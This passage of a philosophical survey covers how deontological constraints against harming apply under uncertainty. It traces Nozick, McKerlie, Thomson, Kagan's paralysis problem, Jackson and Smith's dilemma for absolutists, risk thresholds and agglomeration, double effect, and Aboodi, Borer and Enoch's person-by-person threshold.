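# Deontological constraints against harming and small probabilities of catastrophic outcomes

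## Constraints against harming and the first puzzles about risk, 1974–1989

Many moral theories include deontological constraints, which are rules against certain kinds of acts, such as killing an innocent person, that hold even when breaking them would bring about more good. Philosophers have mostly worked out these rules using examples in which the agent knows how each choice will end. In one such example, the driver of a runaway trolley knows that turning it will kill one person and that not turning it will let five die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that principles drawn from such examples are hard to extend to uncertain cases. For example, a rule against killing does not by itself settle whether someone may do something that only might kill.

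Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, illustrates the difficulty with the case of a man who has a truck full of food for a town suffering a famine. The roads are so bad that the trip would take days, and the food might well arrive too late. He could get there quickly by driving across farmland, but local children often run about in the fields, and his truck is too high for him to see them. Tenenbaum thinks the man may not drive across in July, when the children are on vacation, despite the famine. In September, during the harvest, the adults enforce a strict rule keeping the children out of the fields. The driver is then very confident, though not certain, that he will hit nobody, and Tenenbaum finds it plausible that he is required to cross.

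The cargo and the rule against killing are the same in both months. Tenenbaum gives no figures, but suppose that 200 people will starve unless the truck crosses, and that the chance of killing a child is 1 in 10 in July and 1 in 100,000 in September. The verdict changes at some probability between those two, and it is hard to say which one, or why that one.

### The terms of the debate

Constraints of this kind are agent-centred. A constraint against killing gives each person a stronger reason not to kill than to stop others from killing, so one may not kill even to prevent several killings. Consequentialists judge acts by the goodness of their results and reject such constraints. A simple consequentialist would send the truck across in July too, since the expected loss of a tenth of a life is much smaller than the 200 lives saved.

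An absolute constraint is one that no amount of good can justify breaking, and absolutism is the view that there are such constraints. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, gives as examples Kant on keeping promises and Elizabeth Anscombe on knowingly punishing the innocent. A moderate constraint gives way when enough good is at stake, and its override level is the amount of good required. Someone who thinks one may kill an innocent person to save 1,000 others, but not to save 999, accepts a moderate constraint with an override level of 1,000 lives.

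That settles only the case in which the killing is certain. With 200 lives at stake, a constraint with an override level of 1,000 forbids the driver to run over a child he can see in front of him. Neither this constraint nor an absolute one settles whether he may drive on when a child might be in front of him but probably isn't.

What the driver may do given all the facts, including where every child is, can differ from what he may do given his evidence. An act that is permissible given the agent's evidence is subjectively permissible. If the driver crosses in September and, against all expectation, kills a child, he has done something he ought not to have done in light of the facts, though it was subjectively permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a 1991 example of Frank Jackson's in which the two verdicts also differ. A doctor, Jill, has a patient with a minor skin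 complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but she cannot tell which is which. Given all the facts, she should prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure, and A is certain to be the wrong choice. Given her evidence, she should prescribe A. If a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, then B and C are each worth 0 on average, against 90 for A. An act can therefore be subjectively permissible without being the one most likely to be right given the facts.

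Some writers call a verdict "subjective" if it rests on the agent's actual beliefs and "prospective" if it rests on the agent's evidence. The two differ when the agent forms beliefs carelessly. Throughout, the probability that an agent will kill someone means how strongly the information available to him supports that possibility. It need not match any actual frequency or the agent's own hunch. If the driver convinces himself in July that the fields are empty, his conviction does not lower the risk that matters.

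Constraints also differ in which harms they cover. A constraint may forbid any harm the agent does, or only harm the agent intends, as an end or as a means. The absolutist version of the doctrine of double effect that Huemer considers holds that it is always wrong to harm the innocent intentionally, but not always wrong to harm them as a foreseen side effect of pursuing something good. For example, a pilot who aims at civilians violates a constraint against intended killing, but a pilot who bombs a military target, expecting some civilian deaths, does not.

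The narrower constraint seems to avoid the problem of risk. The pilot cannot know whether his bombs will kill civilians, but perhaps he can be certain that he does not intend them to. If so, an absolutist can forbid even the smallest chance of an intended killing and still leave people free to live their lives. Huemer doubts this for two reasons. First, people may have unconscious intentions, so it is hard to be certain what one intends, although the absolutist could reply by restricting the rule to conscious intentions. Second, and more seriously, most absolutists allow intentional harm to some people, such as wrongful attackers, so they must still decide what to do about a target who is probably, but not certainly, a wrongful attacker. The narrower constraint also does not explain the July verdict. The truck driver intends no harm to any child, so if it is wrong for him to cross, some other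 rule must make it wrong.

### Nozick's question

The puzzle entered modern discussion through Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of the minimal state. Nozick started from the claim that individuals have rights, and that no person or group may do certain things to them without violating those rights. He pictured each person surrounded by a boundary that others may not cross without consent. His rights are close to absolute constraints, although Smith (2024) notes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* that Nozick left room for crossing the boundary to avert "catastrophic moral horror".

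Breaking someone's arm violates their rights, and Nozick asked how small a chance of such a harm also violates those rights. The cut-off could be the same for every harm, or it could fall as the harm gets worse. The simplest version of the second option multiplies the probability of the harm by its size and compares the product with a fixed limit. If a broken arm counts as 10, death as 1,000, and the limit is 1, then a 10 percent chance of breaking an arm and a 0.1 percent chance of killing are both exactly at the limit.

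The limit is hard to set. One might use the smallest harm that would violate a right if it were certain to happen. But the natural-rights tradition in which Nozick worked holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so it recognises no smallest harm. Nozick also suspected that looking for a figure was a mistake. Probability runs continuously from 0 to 1, so a line drawn anywhere except at the two ends is almost bound to look arbitrary. He thought a better theory might fix the line by considerations unrelated to probability that made its position special. Or it might use no line, and sort risky acts by features that sometimes forbid one act while permitting another with a higher expected harm. He added that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory theory of either kind.

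Lacking a cut-off, Nozick considered three ways a community might treat risky acts in the meantime. It might prohibit and punish a risky act, even if the agent pays compensation and no one is harmed. It might allow the act provided the agent compensates those whom it actually harms. Or it might allow the act provided the agent compensates everyone put at risk, harmed or not. The third option makes most sense if imposing a risk is itself a boundary crossing, perhaps because the risk frightens people, but tracing and paying everyone would be enormously expensive. Nozick compared it with Charles Fried's proposal that people agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, each gaining the freedom that he grants to others. This pool avoids the expense of tracing and paying people, but Nozick judged it less fair than payment for every risk, because it would involve constant minor unfairness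 and some major kinds as well. For example, children who die from such risks never enjoy the freedom that was supposed to compensate them.

Death is the hardest case, since nobody can compensate the dead. Nozick suggested that people could sell, while alive, the right to any payment due to their estate. If the payment is 1 million dollars and the chance that it comes due is 1 in 100,000, a buyer would give at most 10 dollars for that right. Everyone at risk then gets something in advance, but the person who dies has received at most 10 dollars.

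Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky act sometimes owe compensation to the person they stop. Any given epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone, and in a society built around the car, forbidding him to drive seriously disadvantages him for the sake of other people's safety, so those who forbid it should compensate him. They would owe nothing to someone they stopped from playing Russian roulette on them. Nozick first explained the difference by saying that driving is part of almost everyone's life. But he saw that almost any act is usual under one description and unusual under another. Playing Russian roulette, for example, can be described as "having fun". He therefore recast the principle in terms of whether the prohibition leaves a person worse off than people normally are.

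Russian roulette shows that the size of the risk cannot be all that matters. Smith supposes a cut-off of 1 in 500,000 and a man who picks a revolver at random out of 100,000 and fires it at a sleeping person. Each revolver has six chambers, and only one revolver is loaded, with a single bullet. The chance that he kills the person is 1 in 600,000, which is below the cut-off, but doing this for amusement still seems outrageous. Making toast also carries a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, and nobody minds. Smith finds Nozick's appeal to what is normal and socially valuable unconvincing here, because toasting bread would be no worse if few people did it, and low-risk roulette would be hardly better if it were a firmly established custom.

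An appeal to intention looks more promising, since the roulette player seems to aim at imposing the risk and the toaster's owner does not. Smith answers with the case of a man whose toaster is broken, and who plays low-risk roulette on a neighbour only because somebody has promised him toast for doing it. His act is scarcely better than the ordinary player's. A defender of double effect might reply that the man intends the risk because he uses it as a means, but the example still suggests that much of the wrong lies in being willing to endanger someone for so little.

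A compensation scheme spreads the cost of risks that a community has decided to accept. It does not determine which risks the community may accept, and it does not help the truck driver in July.

### Rights against risk

In *Rights and Risk*, McKerlie (1986) thought that Nozick's argument about risk could be answered, but still concluded that a morality built on rights cannot handle risk. He thought the problem was more basic than the missing cut-off, because such a morality tests each act against the claims of individuals, one at a time, while risk can be spread over many people.

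His example concerned two ways of disposing of chemical waste, with farmers bearing the danger. Smith discusses a later version with numbers. A landowner can secretly dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who then runs a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, or in a river with a million people downstream, each of whom runs a 1 in a million chance. Suppose a right against being harmed forbids the higher risk but not the lower. Then only dumping in the pond violates anyone's right, and other things being equal, the landowner ought on this view to choose the river. Yet if the risks are independent, the chance that dumping in the river harms at least one person is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent, some 630 times the risk from the pond.

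McKerlie noticed that this dependence on individuals is odd. If his farmers handed their farms over to a single owner or a corporation, the new owner's rights would forbid dumping that the separate farmers' rights had allowed, but he thought the dumping objectionable without any change of ownership. He also considered the reply that the example instead shows that people do not really count risk when they ask whether an act violates rights. He rejected it because the views on which risk makes no difference also face strong objections.

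McKerlie thought two similar examples were less damaging. In what he called "repeated non-offenses", which David Lewis suggested, one person performs a series of risky acts against the same victim, each below the permitted level of risk. With a cut-off of 1 percent, ten independent acts at 0.9 percent each are all permissible, though together they give the victim about an 8.6 percent chance of being harmed. In "conspiracies", different people perform the acts. McKerlie thought it was easier to maintain in these cases that somebody infringes the victim's rights, because all the danger falls on one person, as it does not in the waste case.

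In a note, McKerlie rejected the suggestion that the right in question is a separate right not to be put at risk. Anyone who cannot say how risky an act must be to violate the right not to have one's arm broken will have the same trouble saying which risks violate the right not to be put at risk of a broken arm.

Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, examined this supposed right at length and declined to accept it. She started from the Harm Thesis, that people have claims against others not to be harmed by them. A claim is a right that puts someone else under a duty. The thesis covers harm without fault. If a man flips a light switch and, through coincidences nobody could have foreseen, burns his neighbour, he has infringed a claim of the neighbour's. Thomson then described a man, D, who clears his land by throwing logs into the highway. A passer-by, C, sees a log in time and does not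 trip. D seems to have acted wrongly, although he harmed nobody. The Risk Thesis, that people have claims against others not to have risks of harm imposed on them, would explain why, and Thomson granted that it would be a boon to moral theory if true.

One argument for the Risk Thesis treats a risk as a kind of harm. The argument is that people often prefer a certain bruise to a small chance of death, so exposing someone to that chance puts him at a disadvantage and thereby harms him. Thomson replied with a game of Russian roulette in which the gun does not fire and the victim never learns of the game. It is hard to find any harm he has suffered. Preferring a minor harm to the risk of a major one does not make the risk a harm.

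Thomson also did not see where the claims would stop. C walks the highway every morning and others use it now and then, but a man who was in Hong Kong that day might also have changed his plans, flown in and tripped. If imposing any risk infringes a claim, D has infringed a claim of everyone in the universe who could have reached that log. Restricting the thesis to high risks again raises the question of how high a risk must be. Thomson added that D risked no single harm, so the risk of harm he imposed has no definite size. The roulette player, with one bullet and six chambers, imposes a one-in-six chance of a definite harm, whereas the log might have caused a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck.

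Her own account separates wrongness from rights. Playing roulette on someone is wrong because it imposes a high risk of harm without justification, and the explanation need not appeal to a claim held by the victim. D's log posed too small a danger to any one walker to explain why dumping it was wrong. The wrongness depends on a law against dumping logs, which exists partly because the danger would grow dramatically if everyone were free to dump them. If the town had set aside a stretch of highway for debris, D would have done nothing wrong by dumping the log there, even if C chose to walk there every day.

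Smith thinks this understates the roulette victim's complaint. The victim would surely regard the act as a violation of his rights, and it has the usual signs of one: no amount of pleasure could justify it, he or a bystander could use force to prevent it, and the player could deserve punishment. The two disagree about whether these signs are enough to establish a right, and Smith himself treats them as defeasible evidence.

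If Thomson is right, the constraint against risking someone's life need not be as stringent as the right not to be killed. She allowed that there may be good reason to impose even a high risk, which makes the September crossing easy to defend. The July crossing is a harder case. Two hundred lives look like a very good reason to take a 1 in 10 chance of killing one child, so someone who still thinks that crossing is wrong needs a stronger objection than a risk that good reasons can justify.

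### The paralysis problem

In *The limits of morality*, Kagan (1989) argued for consequentialism against ordinary moral belief. Kagan's 1991 précis of the book describes one of its two main targets as the conviction that certain acts are forbidden even if performing them would promote the overall good. Anyone who wants to refute that conviction can use risk to make an effective argument. Suppose that a defender of constraints, to avoid an arbitrary cut-off, forbids every act that has any chance of killing an innocent person. This would forbid driving a friend to the airport, since a pedestrian might step into the road, and even making toast. An agent who obeyed the ban could do almost nothing.

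Thomson pointed out that a person can cause harm by failing to act, as when a railway switchman forgets to throw a switch and a train takes the wrong track and crashes. If the constraint covers such failures, even sitting still risks violating it. Other absolute rules raise the same difficulty. Huemer observes that anything a person does has some chance of breaking a promise he made and has forgotten, so an absolutist about promises who tolerates no risk has to conclude that every act is wrong. The paralysis problem is that if any chance of a violation forbids an act, almost every act is forbidden.

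According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a morality that demanded certainty of violating no constraint against killing would be plainly excessive, even if people could meet the demand by doing nothing, as a defender of constraints might insist. It would also rule out institutions that almost everybody thinks permissible. Huemer's example is Anscombe's rule that one must never knowingly punish the innocent. If courts convict only when each defendant is 99.9 percent certain to be guilty, about ten of every 10,000 people convicted will be innocent, and the officials who set up the system know this in advance. Requiring complete certainty would mean punishing nobody.

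The difficulty is acute for libertarians because they hold that rights against interference are so strong and broad. Sobel, in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, gives the examples of very mildly toxic pollution and the risk from planes flying overhead. If each person has very powerful rights against such things, everyone else loses the liberty that the rights were supposed to protect. Sobel credits Nozick with seeing this.

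At the other extreme, a constraint that applied only when the agent was certain of killing would hardly ever apply, since hardly anything is certain. It would permit the roulette player to pull the trigger with five bullets in six chambers. Tenenbaum traces this dilemma to Nozick and McKerlie: if deontological prohibitions are not sensitive to degrees of risk, they permit either everything or nothing. Paralysis is an objection to one way of applying constraints to risk, and it refutes constraints themselves only if every other way fails too.

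The work of these years left open how much weight a constraint against harming has when an act only risks the harm. The constraint might have the same weight as when the harm is certain, a share of that weight, or none. In 2006 Frank Jackson and Michael Smith used this question to pose a dilemma for absolutists, who seemed to need either an infinite disvalue for each violation or a risk threshold, a probability above which a risky act is forbidden as if the violation were certain. Philosophers were still proposing accounts of a right against risk in the 2020s. The question now also bears on AI development, since some people think that building advanced AI carries a small chance of killing everyone.

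## Jackson and Smith's dilemma for absolute prohibitions, 2006

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith describe a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, and we do not know whether he is causing the avalanche on purpose.

If the skier is trying to murder the ten people, most absolutists think that others may kill him to stop him. If he is innocent, Jackson and Smith assume that someone who accepts an absolute constraint against killing the innocent must let the avalanche happen. The absolutist therefore has a clear verdict in both cases, but these verdicts don't yet settle what a person with a rifle may do if she thinks the skier is probably, but not certainly, a murderer.

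Huemer points out that many absolutists, including Anscombe and Nozick, would reject the assumption, because they would allow people to kill someone who threatens others without meaning to. The skier's intentions would then not matter, and the case would raise no puzzle for them. Huemer therefore preferred to discuss punishing the innocent, where the prohibition is much less controversial. The skier is still a good model for any constraint that protects some people and not others, since an agent can be unsure whether a given person is protected.

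### Which theories the argument targets

In one sense nearly every moral theory is absolutist. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, quotes Jackson and Smith's concession that "classical utilitarianism absolutely prohibits doing actions that fail to maximize utility". They set this sort of absolutism aside because whether an act maximises utility depends on the alternatives. If the person with the rifle could also stop the skier by shouting, shooting him would fail to maximise utility, but if shouting were useless, the same shot might maximise it. Whether the shot kills an innocent person does not depend on what else the shooter could have done. Jackson and Smith object to prohibitions that, like one on killing the innocent, apply to an act whatever its alternatives, and they find such prohibitions in Kant and the Catholic tradition.

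The exclusion matters because violations of the utilitarian's prohibition vary in size. An act can fall short of the best available result by a little or a lot, so a utilitarian can multiply each possible shortfall by its probability and choose the act with the smallest expected shortfall. She needs no further rule for risky acts. Under an absolute constraint, an act either is or is not the killing of an innocent person, so there is no obvious quantity to multiply by a probability.

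Lee-Stronach thinks independence from alternatives is not quite what matters to the absolutist. He imagines that we could secure society's future happiness by having an innocent child tortured in isolation. An absolutist refuses because no amount of happiness for others can justify that wrong. Someone can hold this view and still compare options by how wrong they are, for example by forbidding any act that does more wrong than some available alternative. So the absolutist has more possible rules for risk than Jackson and Smith's definition suggests.

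The argument would also be of limited interest if there were no absolutists. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, complained that "hardly any (secular) contemporary deontologist is an absolutist". Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, answers with Huemer's list of absolutists, which includes Anscombe, Alan Donagan, Thomas Nagel and Alan Gewirth. Tarsney also thinks that absolutism shows the problem most clearly. A moderate can give each violation a finite weight and multiply it by the probability, although Tarsney believes this gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology.

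### Any chance, or only certainty

As the truck driver's case showed, an absolute constraint does not by itself settle what to do when an act might violate it. An absolutist might try to avoid adding a rule for such cases by making the answer depend on the facts, so that one may shoot the skier if and only if he is guilty. Tarsney rejects this answer because ordinary people could not use it. The person with the rifle already knows that she may shoot only a guilty skier, but she cannot tell whether he is guilty.

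Suppose, then, that any chance of a violation forbids an act. This leads to the paralysis problem, which Kagan also pressed against constraints. The rule should be hard to accept in the skier case even for someone willing to live a very restricted life. Even if the skier has announced that he wants the ten dead and left a signed confession at the hotel, there is still some chance that he was joking or that somebody else wrote the confession, so the rule requires us to let the ten die.

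If the constraint instead applies only when a violation is certain, it would not protect the skier even if we were 99.9 percent sure that he was an innocent tourist. It need not follow that we should shoot him to save ten lives. Huemer notes that absolutists who choose this option may still insist that the benefits of a risky act be much larger than its costs, for example by requiring 1,000 lives instead of ten. But they must accept that some number of lives would justify the shot unless we are completely sure that the skier is innocent. Since hardly anyone is ever completely sure, the absolutist would in practice behave exactly like someone with a moderate constraint.

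### Infinite disvalue

Decision theorists usually evaluate a risky act by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. One can fit an absolute constraint into this method by giving every violation infinite disvalue, so that no finite amount of good makes up for it. Tarsney adopts such a model from a 2010 paper by Colyvan, Cox and Steele. It assigns a value of minus infinity to any outcome of an absolutely prohibited act and plus infinity to any outcome of an absolutely obligatory act.

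Suppose letting the ten die counts as −10 and shooting a guilty skier counts as 0. The table gives the expected value of shooting when killing an innocent person counts as −1,000 and when it counts as minus infinity.

| Chance that the skier is innocent | Innocent death counts as −1,000 | Innocent death counts as −∞ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −0.001 | −∞ |
| 0.5% | −5 | −∞ |
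| 4% | −40 | −∞ |
| 100% | −1,000 | −∞ |

With the finite figure, shooting is better than letting the ten die whenever the chance that the skier is innocent is below 1 percent. With the infinite figure, shooting is worse whenever there is any chance that the skier is innocent, because any positive fraction of minus infinity is still minus infinity. On this model, any chance of a violation therefore forbids an act, which leads to paralysis.

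The model also assigns the same value to every act that risks a violation. If we could save the ten by shooting either a man who is 1 percent likely to be innocent or a man who is 99 percent likely to be, both shots would have a value of minus infinity, and the model would give no reason to prefer the first. A small chance of killing one innocent person would also have the same value as the certainty of killing a thousand. If every option, including going home, carries some chance of a violation, then all the options have the same value and the model does not help us choose. This conflicts with a condition that Lee-Stronach places on any adequate theory, that when we must choose between two otherwise equally good acts, only the less wrongful one is permissible.

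Absolute obligations make the problem worse. Suppose there is an even chance that the shot is absolutely forbidden and an even chance that it is absolutely obligatory, because the shooter once swore to protect the ten. Its expected value is then half of minus infinity plus half of plus infinity, which is undefined.

As Tarsney explains their view, Colyvan, Cox and Steele use infinite wrongness only to represent the fact that moral prohibitions always outrank other reasons, and do not claim that a Kantian who refuses to lie is thinking about infinite quantities. This is a fair defence of the model as a description of choices under certainty, but it does not help with risk, because multiplying an infinite value by 1 percent or by 99 percent gives the same answer. An absolutist could instead compare acts first by their chance of a violation and then by the good they do, as lexicographic models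 do. She would then prefer the 1 percent shot to the 99 percent shot. But if going home carried no risk of a violation, she would have to go home and let the ten die.

### A risk threshold and two skiers

An absolutist can avoid both extremes by adopting a risk threshold. The shooter may then weigh the good and bad results of shooting if the chance that the skier is innocent is below the threshold, but no amount of good can justify the shot if the chance is above it. Jackson and Smith objected that such a threshold permits some acts individually but forbids them together, which is the agglomeration problem.

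Suppose the threshold is 5 percent, and two skiers on separate mountains are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. Each skier is 4 percent likely to be innocent. The chance of killing an innocent person by shooting the first skier is below the threshold, and ten lives are at stake, so let us assume that we may shoot him. For the same reason, we may shoot the second. But if we shoot both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84 percent. That is above the threshold, so we may not shoot both, even though doing so would save twenty people.

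This figure assumes that each skier's guilt is independent of the other's. If the two were certainly working together, so that either both were guilty or both innocent, the chance of killing an innocent person would stay at 4 percent. With independent skiers, that chance rises, but each shot has the same balance of good and bad as it would alone, and neither changes the effects of the other. The second shot doubles the expected number of innocent deaths, from 0.04 to 0.08, and also doubles the number of people saved.

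The threshold also makes the verdict depend on how we count acts. A shooter who fires two rifles, one after the other, performs two acts, each with a 4 percent risk. If she connects the rifles to a single trigger, she performs one act with a 7.84 percent risk, though the same people live and die either way. Lee-Stronach regards this dependence on description as another form of the agglomeration problem.

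Some failures of agglomeration are not paradoxical. A reviewer of *Permissibility and the aggregation of risks* pointed out that two harmless acts can each be permissible although doing both would break a promise. If I have promised not to work both days of a weekend, I may work on either day, but the promise links the two acts, so if I work on Saturday I may not work on Sunday. Nothing similar links the acts in the skiers case, unless the threshold itself does. Huemer later based a principle on this difference.

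An absolutist could accept that link and hold that after shooting the first skier we may not shoot the second. But it would be strange to tell the ten people under the second mountain that we must let them die because we shot the first skier, when a passer-by who had shot no one could permissibly save them. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied differently, applying the threshold to the risk that each skier faces rather than to the total risk.

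The principle at stake, which Tarsney describes as agglomeration for "ought", is that if we ought to do one thing and ought to do another, we ought to do both. Threshold views seem to violate it whenever the benefits are large enough to make each risky act a duty. If we must shoot each of two skiers to save the people below him, we must do two things that we are forbidden to do together. Someone could accept the odd result that each act is permitted but doing both is forbidden, and still object to duties of this kind.

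The same thing happens over time, as in McKerlie's repeated non-offenses. In Lee-Stronach's version, we can secure society's happiness by running a small risk every week that a child will live in torture. If the risk is 0.1 percent a week and the threshold is 5 percent, the combined risk is about 4.97 percent after 51 weeks and about 5.07 percent after 52. Taking the risk in any one week is permissible on its own, but a policy of taking it every week for a year is forbidden. If the threshold is lowered to 1 percent, the conflict still arises, but in the eleventh week.

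More sophisticated thresholds face the dilemma too. Lee-Stronach considers theories that forbid an act whenever some feature of its possible outcomes and their probabilities passes a fixed limit. The feature might be the probability of a violation, the expected number of violations, or the spread of the results. He proves that no such theory can do all of the following: give a verdict on every act, permit some risks, forbid some acts that fall short of certain violation, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. This is because permissible risks can add up until they match the profile of a forbidden act.

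He notes two ways to resist the result. An absolutist could hold that one way of describing acts is privileged, so that we should never compare two shots with one combined shot. Or she could hold that a series of acts always has moral properties that a single act lacks, so the two are never equivalent. Either move restores consistency, but the absolutist would still have to explain why it should matter morally whether the two rifles share a trigger.

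The threshold also fits poorly with the idea that benefits can justify risks at all. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, gives the reason that critics find persuasive. If some amount of good justifies a small risk, it seems that a larger amount should justify a larger risk. Suppose that saving ten people justifies a 4.9 percent risk of killing an innocent skier. It is hard to see why saving a million people would not justify a 5.1 percent risk. An absolutist with a 5 percent threshold must deny that it would, because above the threshold no amount of good justifies the risk.

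Huemer showed that the same difficulties affect any view with a lexical priority, on which one consideration always comes before another, however much of the other is at stake. One example is Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Suppose a donor has $20,000, and each of two struggling artists needs $10,000 to keep working. The money could instead greatly improve the lives of poor people. With a 5 percent threshold and a 4 percent chance that each artist will produce a masterpiece, each gift is a mistake on its own, because the money would do more good for the poor. But the two gifts together have a 7.84 percent chance of producing a masterpiece, so the donor should apparently make both. This reverses the skiers case, where two permissible acts are forbidden in combination. Critics of constraints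 therefore cannot treat the problem as specific to people who believe in rights.

### The reply from double effect

An absolutist who accepts the doctrine of double effect absolutely prohibits only intended harm. Since people seem to know what they intend, she may still hope to keep the rule that an act is forbidden if there is any chance it violates her constraint.

Huemer's first doubt about this reply, that people may have unconscious intentions, built on an objection from Jackson and Smith. Huemer argued that a rule that tolerates no risk applies as soon as there is some probability that unconscious intentions exist and some probability that the agent has one now, so nobody has to show that they exist. If a driver gives a 1 percent chance to the first, and a 1 in 1,000 chance to the second if the first is true, she has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking the rule by driving to work, unless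 the rule covers only conscious intentions.

That restriction does not help with the skier, who illustrates Huemer's second doubt, about targets who are probably but not certainly wrongful attackers. The shooter knows that she intends to shoot him, but she still needs to know how likely his innocence must be before the constraint forbids shooting him.

A defender of double effect might try to make the victim's innocence part of the intention. Jackson and Smith considered the principle that it is absolutely forbidden to perform an act "under the description" of intentionally killing someone innocent. They found it hard to interpret and concluded that it fails. Huemer thought that people simply perform acts or do not, and never perform them under a description. But an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. If a man opens a window to cool a room and wakes his neighbour's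 dog, his act is intentional under the description "opening the window" but not under the description "waking the dog". Huemer therefore offered the defender a better principle, that an act is wrong whenever it is intentional under the description "harming someone innocent".

This would give the person with the rifle an answer. She shoots the skier to stop an avalanche, and his innocence, if he is innocent, plays no part in her plan. She would therefore not be intentionally killing an innocent person, however likely it is that he is innocent.

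The principle permits far too much. Huemer's example is a pilot who plans to bomb a civilian population centre to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The bombing is virtually certain to kill many innocent people, and it will save many more lives by shortening the war. Writers on double effect treat this as a standard case of what the doctrine forbids. But there are three accounts of when an act is intentional under a description, and the pilot has a defence on each.

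On the first, he must intend his act to be a case of harming the innocent, and he replies that he does not care whether the people he kills are innocent. On the second, his act must harm the innocent for his plan to succeed fully, and he replies that the plan would have worked just as well if, improbably, all the inhabitants had been combatants. On the third, the fact that his act harms the innocent must be part of his reason for doing it, and he replies that his reason is to frighten the enemy, which he could have done by killing combatants.

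Huemer assumes that defenders of double effect will not accept any of this. They will tell the pilot that he violated the constraint because he intentionally harmed the inhabitants and had good reason to believe that they were innocent. This seems to be the right reply, but the problem returns because reasons to believe something can be strong or weak. Defenders must now decide how probable someone's innocence must be before nobody may intentionally harm him. The doctrine does remove driving and making toast from the acts that the problem affects, but it leaves war, policing, criminal punishment and the skier, where people most want a rule.

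### The implementation problem, 2014–2016

The 2008 reply by Aboodi, Borer and Enoch led Jackson and Smith to return to the subject. In April 2014 Jackson gave a talk in Bundoora, Australia, based on their joint work. According to PhilEvents' *The implementation problem for deontology* (2014), the talk began with someone who is convinced that the right thing to do is whatever God approves of, but is uncertain what that is. It addressed the question for deontological theories in general, not only absolutist ones.

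Jackson and Smith's *The Implementation Problem for Deontology* (2016) is a chapter in a collection on the weighing of reasons. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, ethical theories mostly concern what makes an act right, such as maximising happiness, doing what God would approve of, or following principles that no one could reasonably reject. Philosophers who defend such theories typically say much less about how to implement them.

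The example of God's approval shows why this is harder for some theories than for others. Suppose a believer thinks it 60 percent likely that God approves of an operation and 40 percent likely that he forbids it. The case of the three drugs showed that choosing whatever is most likely to have his approval can be a bad policy. To do better, she needs to know how strongly God disapproves of the operation if he forbids it, compared with how strongly he disapproves of leaving the patient ill. Her theory includes only approval or its absence, whereas a theory that aims to maximise happiness already includes amounts of this kind. Tarsney similarly argues that we cannot naturally read Kantian theories as assigning finite degrees of rightness that could be multiplied by probabilities.

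The wider question also covers moderate constraints. They too need a rule for risk, though a natural one is to adjust the override level in proportion to the risk.

Tarsney also credits the chapter with a second objection to risk thresholds, that any particular threshold seems arbitrary. Nozick had suspected this, and Douglas Portmore raised the same objection, also in 2006. Tarsney illustrates it with a man who has tickets to a big game and dimly remembers promising to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. It would be odd if going to the game were absolutely prohibited when the probability that he made the promise is 28 percent, but not wrong at all when it is 27 percent. It is also unclear how anyone could find out that the threshold was there.

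A defender could answer that the line is vague, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. This makes the jump between 27 and 28 percent less of a problem. But even a vague line has to lie in some region, and the defender still has to explain why it lies around 5 percent and not around 50. Vagueness also wouldn't solve the agglomeration problem, because someone who takes a clearly permissible risk every week will eventually have taken a total risk that is clearly forbidden.

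## The threshold applied person by person, 2008–2010

The agglomeration problem depends on applying a risk threshold to the total chance that an agent will kill someone innocent. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, argued that absolutists can use a threshold and avoid this problem as long as their constraint rests on considerations about the individual victim, such as what he is entitled to object to. The threshold then limits the risk that an act imposes on each person separately, and the chance that somebody or other is wronged does not count in itself.

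### What each skier can object to

Suppose again that the threshold is 5 percent and that each of Jackson and Smith's two skiers is 4 percent likely to be innocent. The first skier could object to being shot on weak evidence of his guilt, but the evidence is strong enough, because 4 percent is below the threshold. The shooter's plan to also shoot a man on another mountain doesn't strengthen the skier's objection, because it has no bearing on whether he is innocent. The second skier has no better objection. The 7.84 percent chance that at least one of them is innocent is a fact about the pair, and the pair is not a further person who could object to it.

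The shooter may therefore shoot both men and save all twenty people. The verdict also no longer depends on how we count her acts. Whether she fires two rifles in turn, connects them to one trigger or, in a variant that Tarsney discusses, hits both men with a single bullet, each man is 4 percent likely to be innocent.

The same reasoning covers any number of people. If there were 1,000 skiers on separate mountains, about 40 would be innocent, and the shooter could be practically certain of killing someone innocent if she shot everyone. The constraint would still permit her to shoot them all. On Huemer's reading of the view, the results of the shots must also be good enough to justify the risk, so the 40 deaths count against shooting, but only as bad results to be weighed against the 10,000 people she would save.

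Only absolutists with the right reasons for their constraint can give this reply. It fits Nozick's boundaries well, since they belong to the people they protect. It fits less well for an absolutist who refuses to kill mainly because she does not want to become a killer. She is the same person on both mountains, and if she shoots both skiers there is a 7.84 percent chance that she will have killed someone innocent. Huemer cites Cardinal Newman's view that a single venial sin is worse than any amount of worldly suffering. Someone who avoids killing because it is a sin in this sense has reason to care about her total chance of sinning, no matter how many victims the risk is spread across.

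Defenders of the reply must also accept the result that McKerlie found objectionable, since dumping waste in the river can satisfy the constraint's threshold while dumping it in the pond does not. An individualist can still oppose dumping in the river because the expected harm outweighs the benefit, but she can't say that it violates the constraint.

### Convicting people who may be innocent

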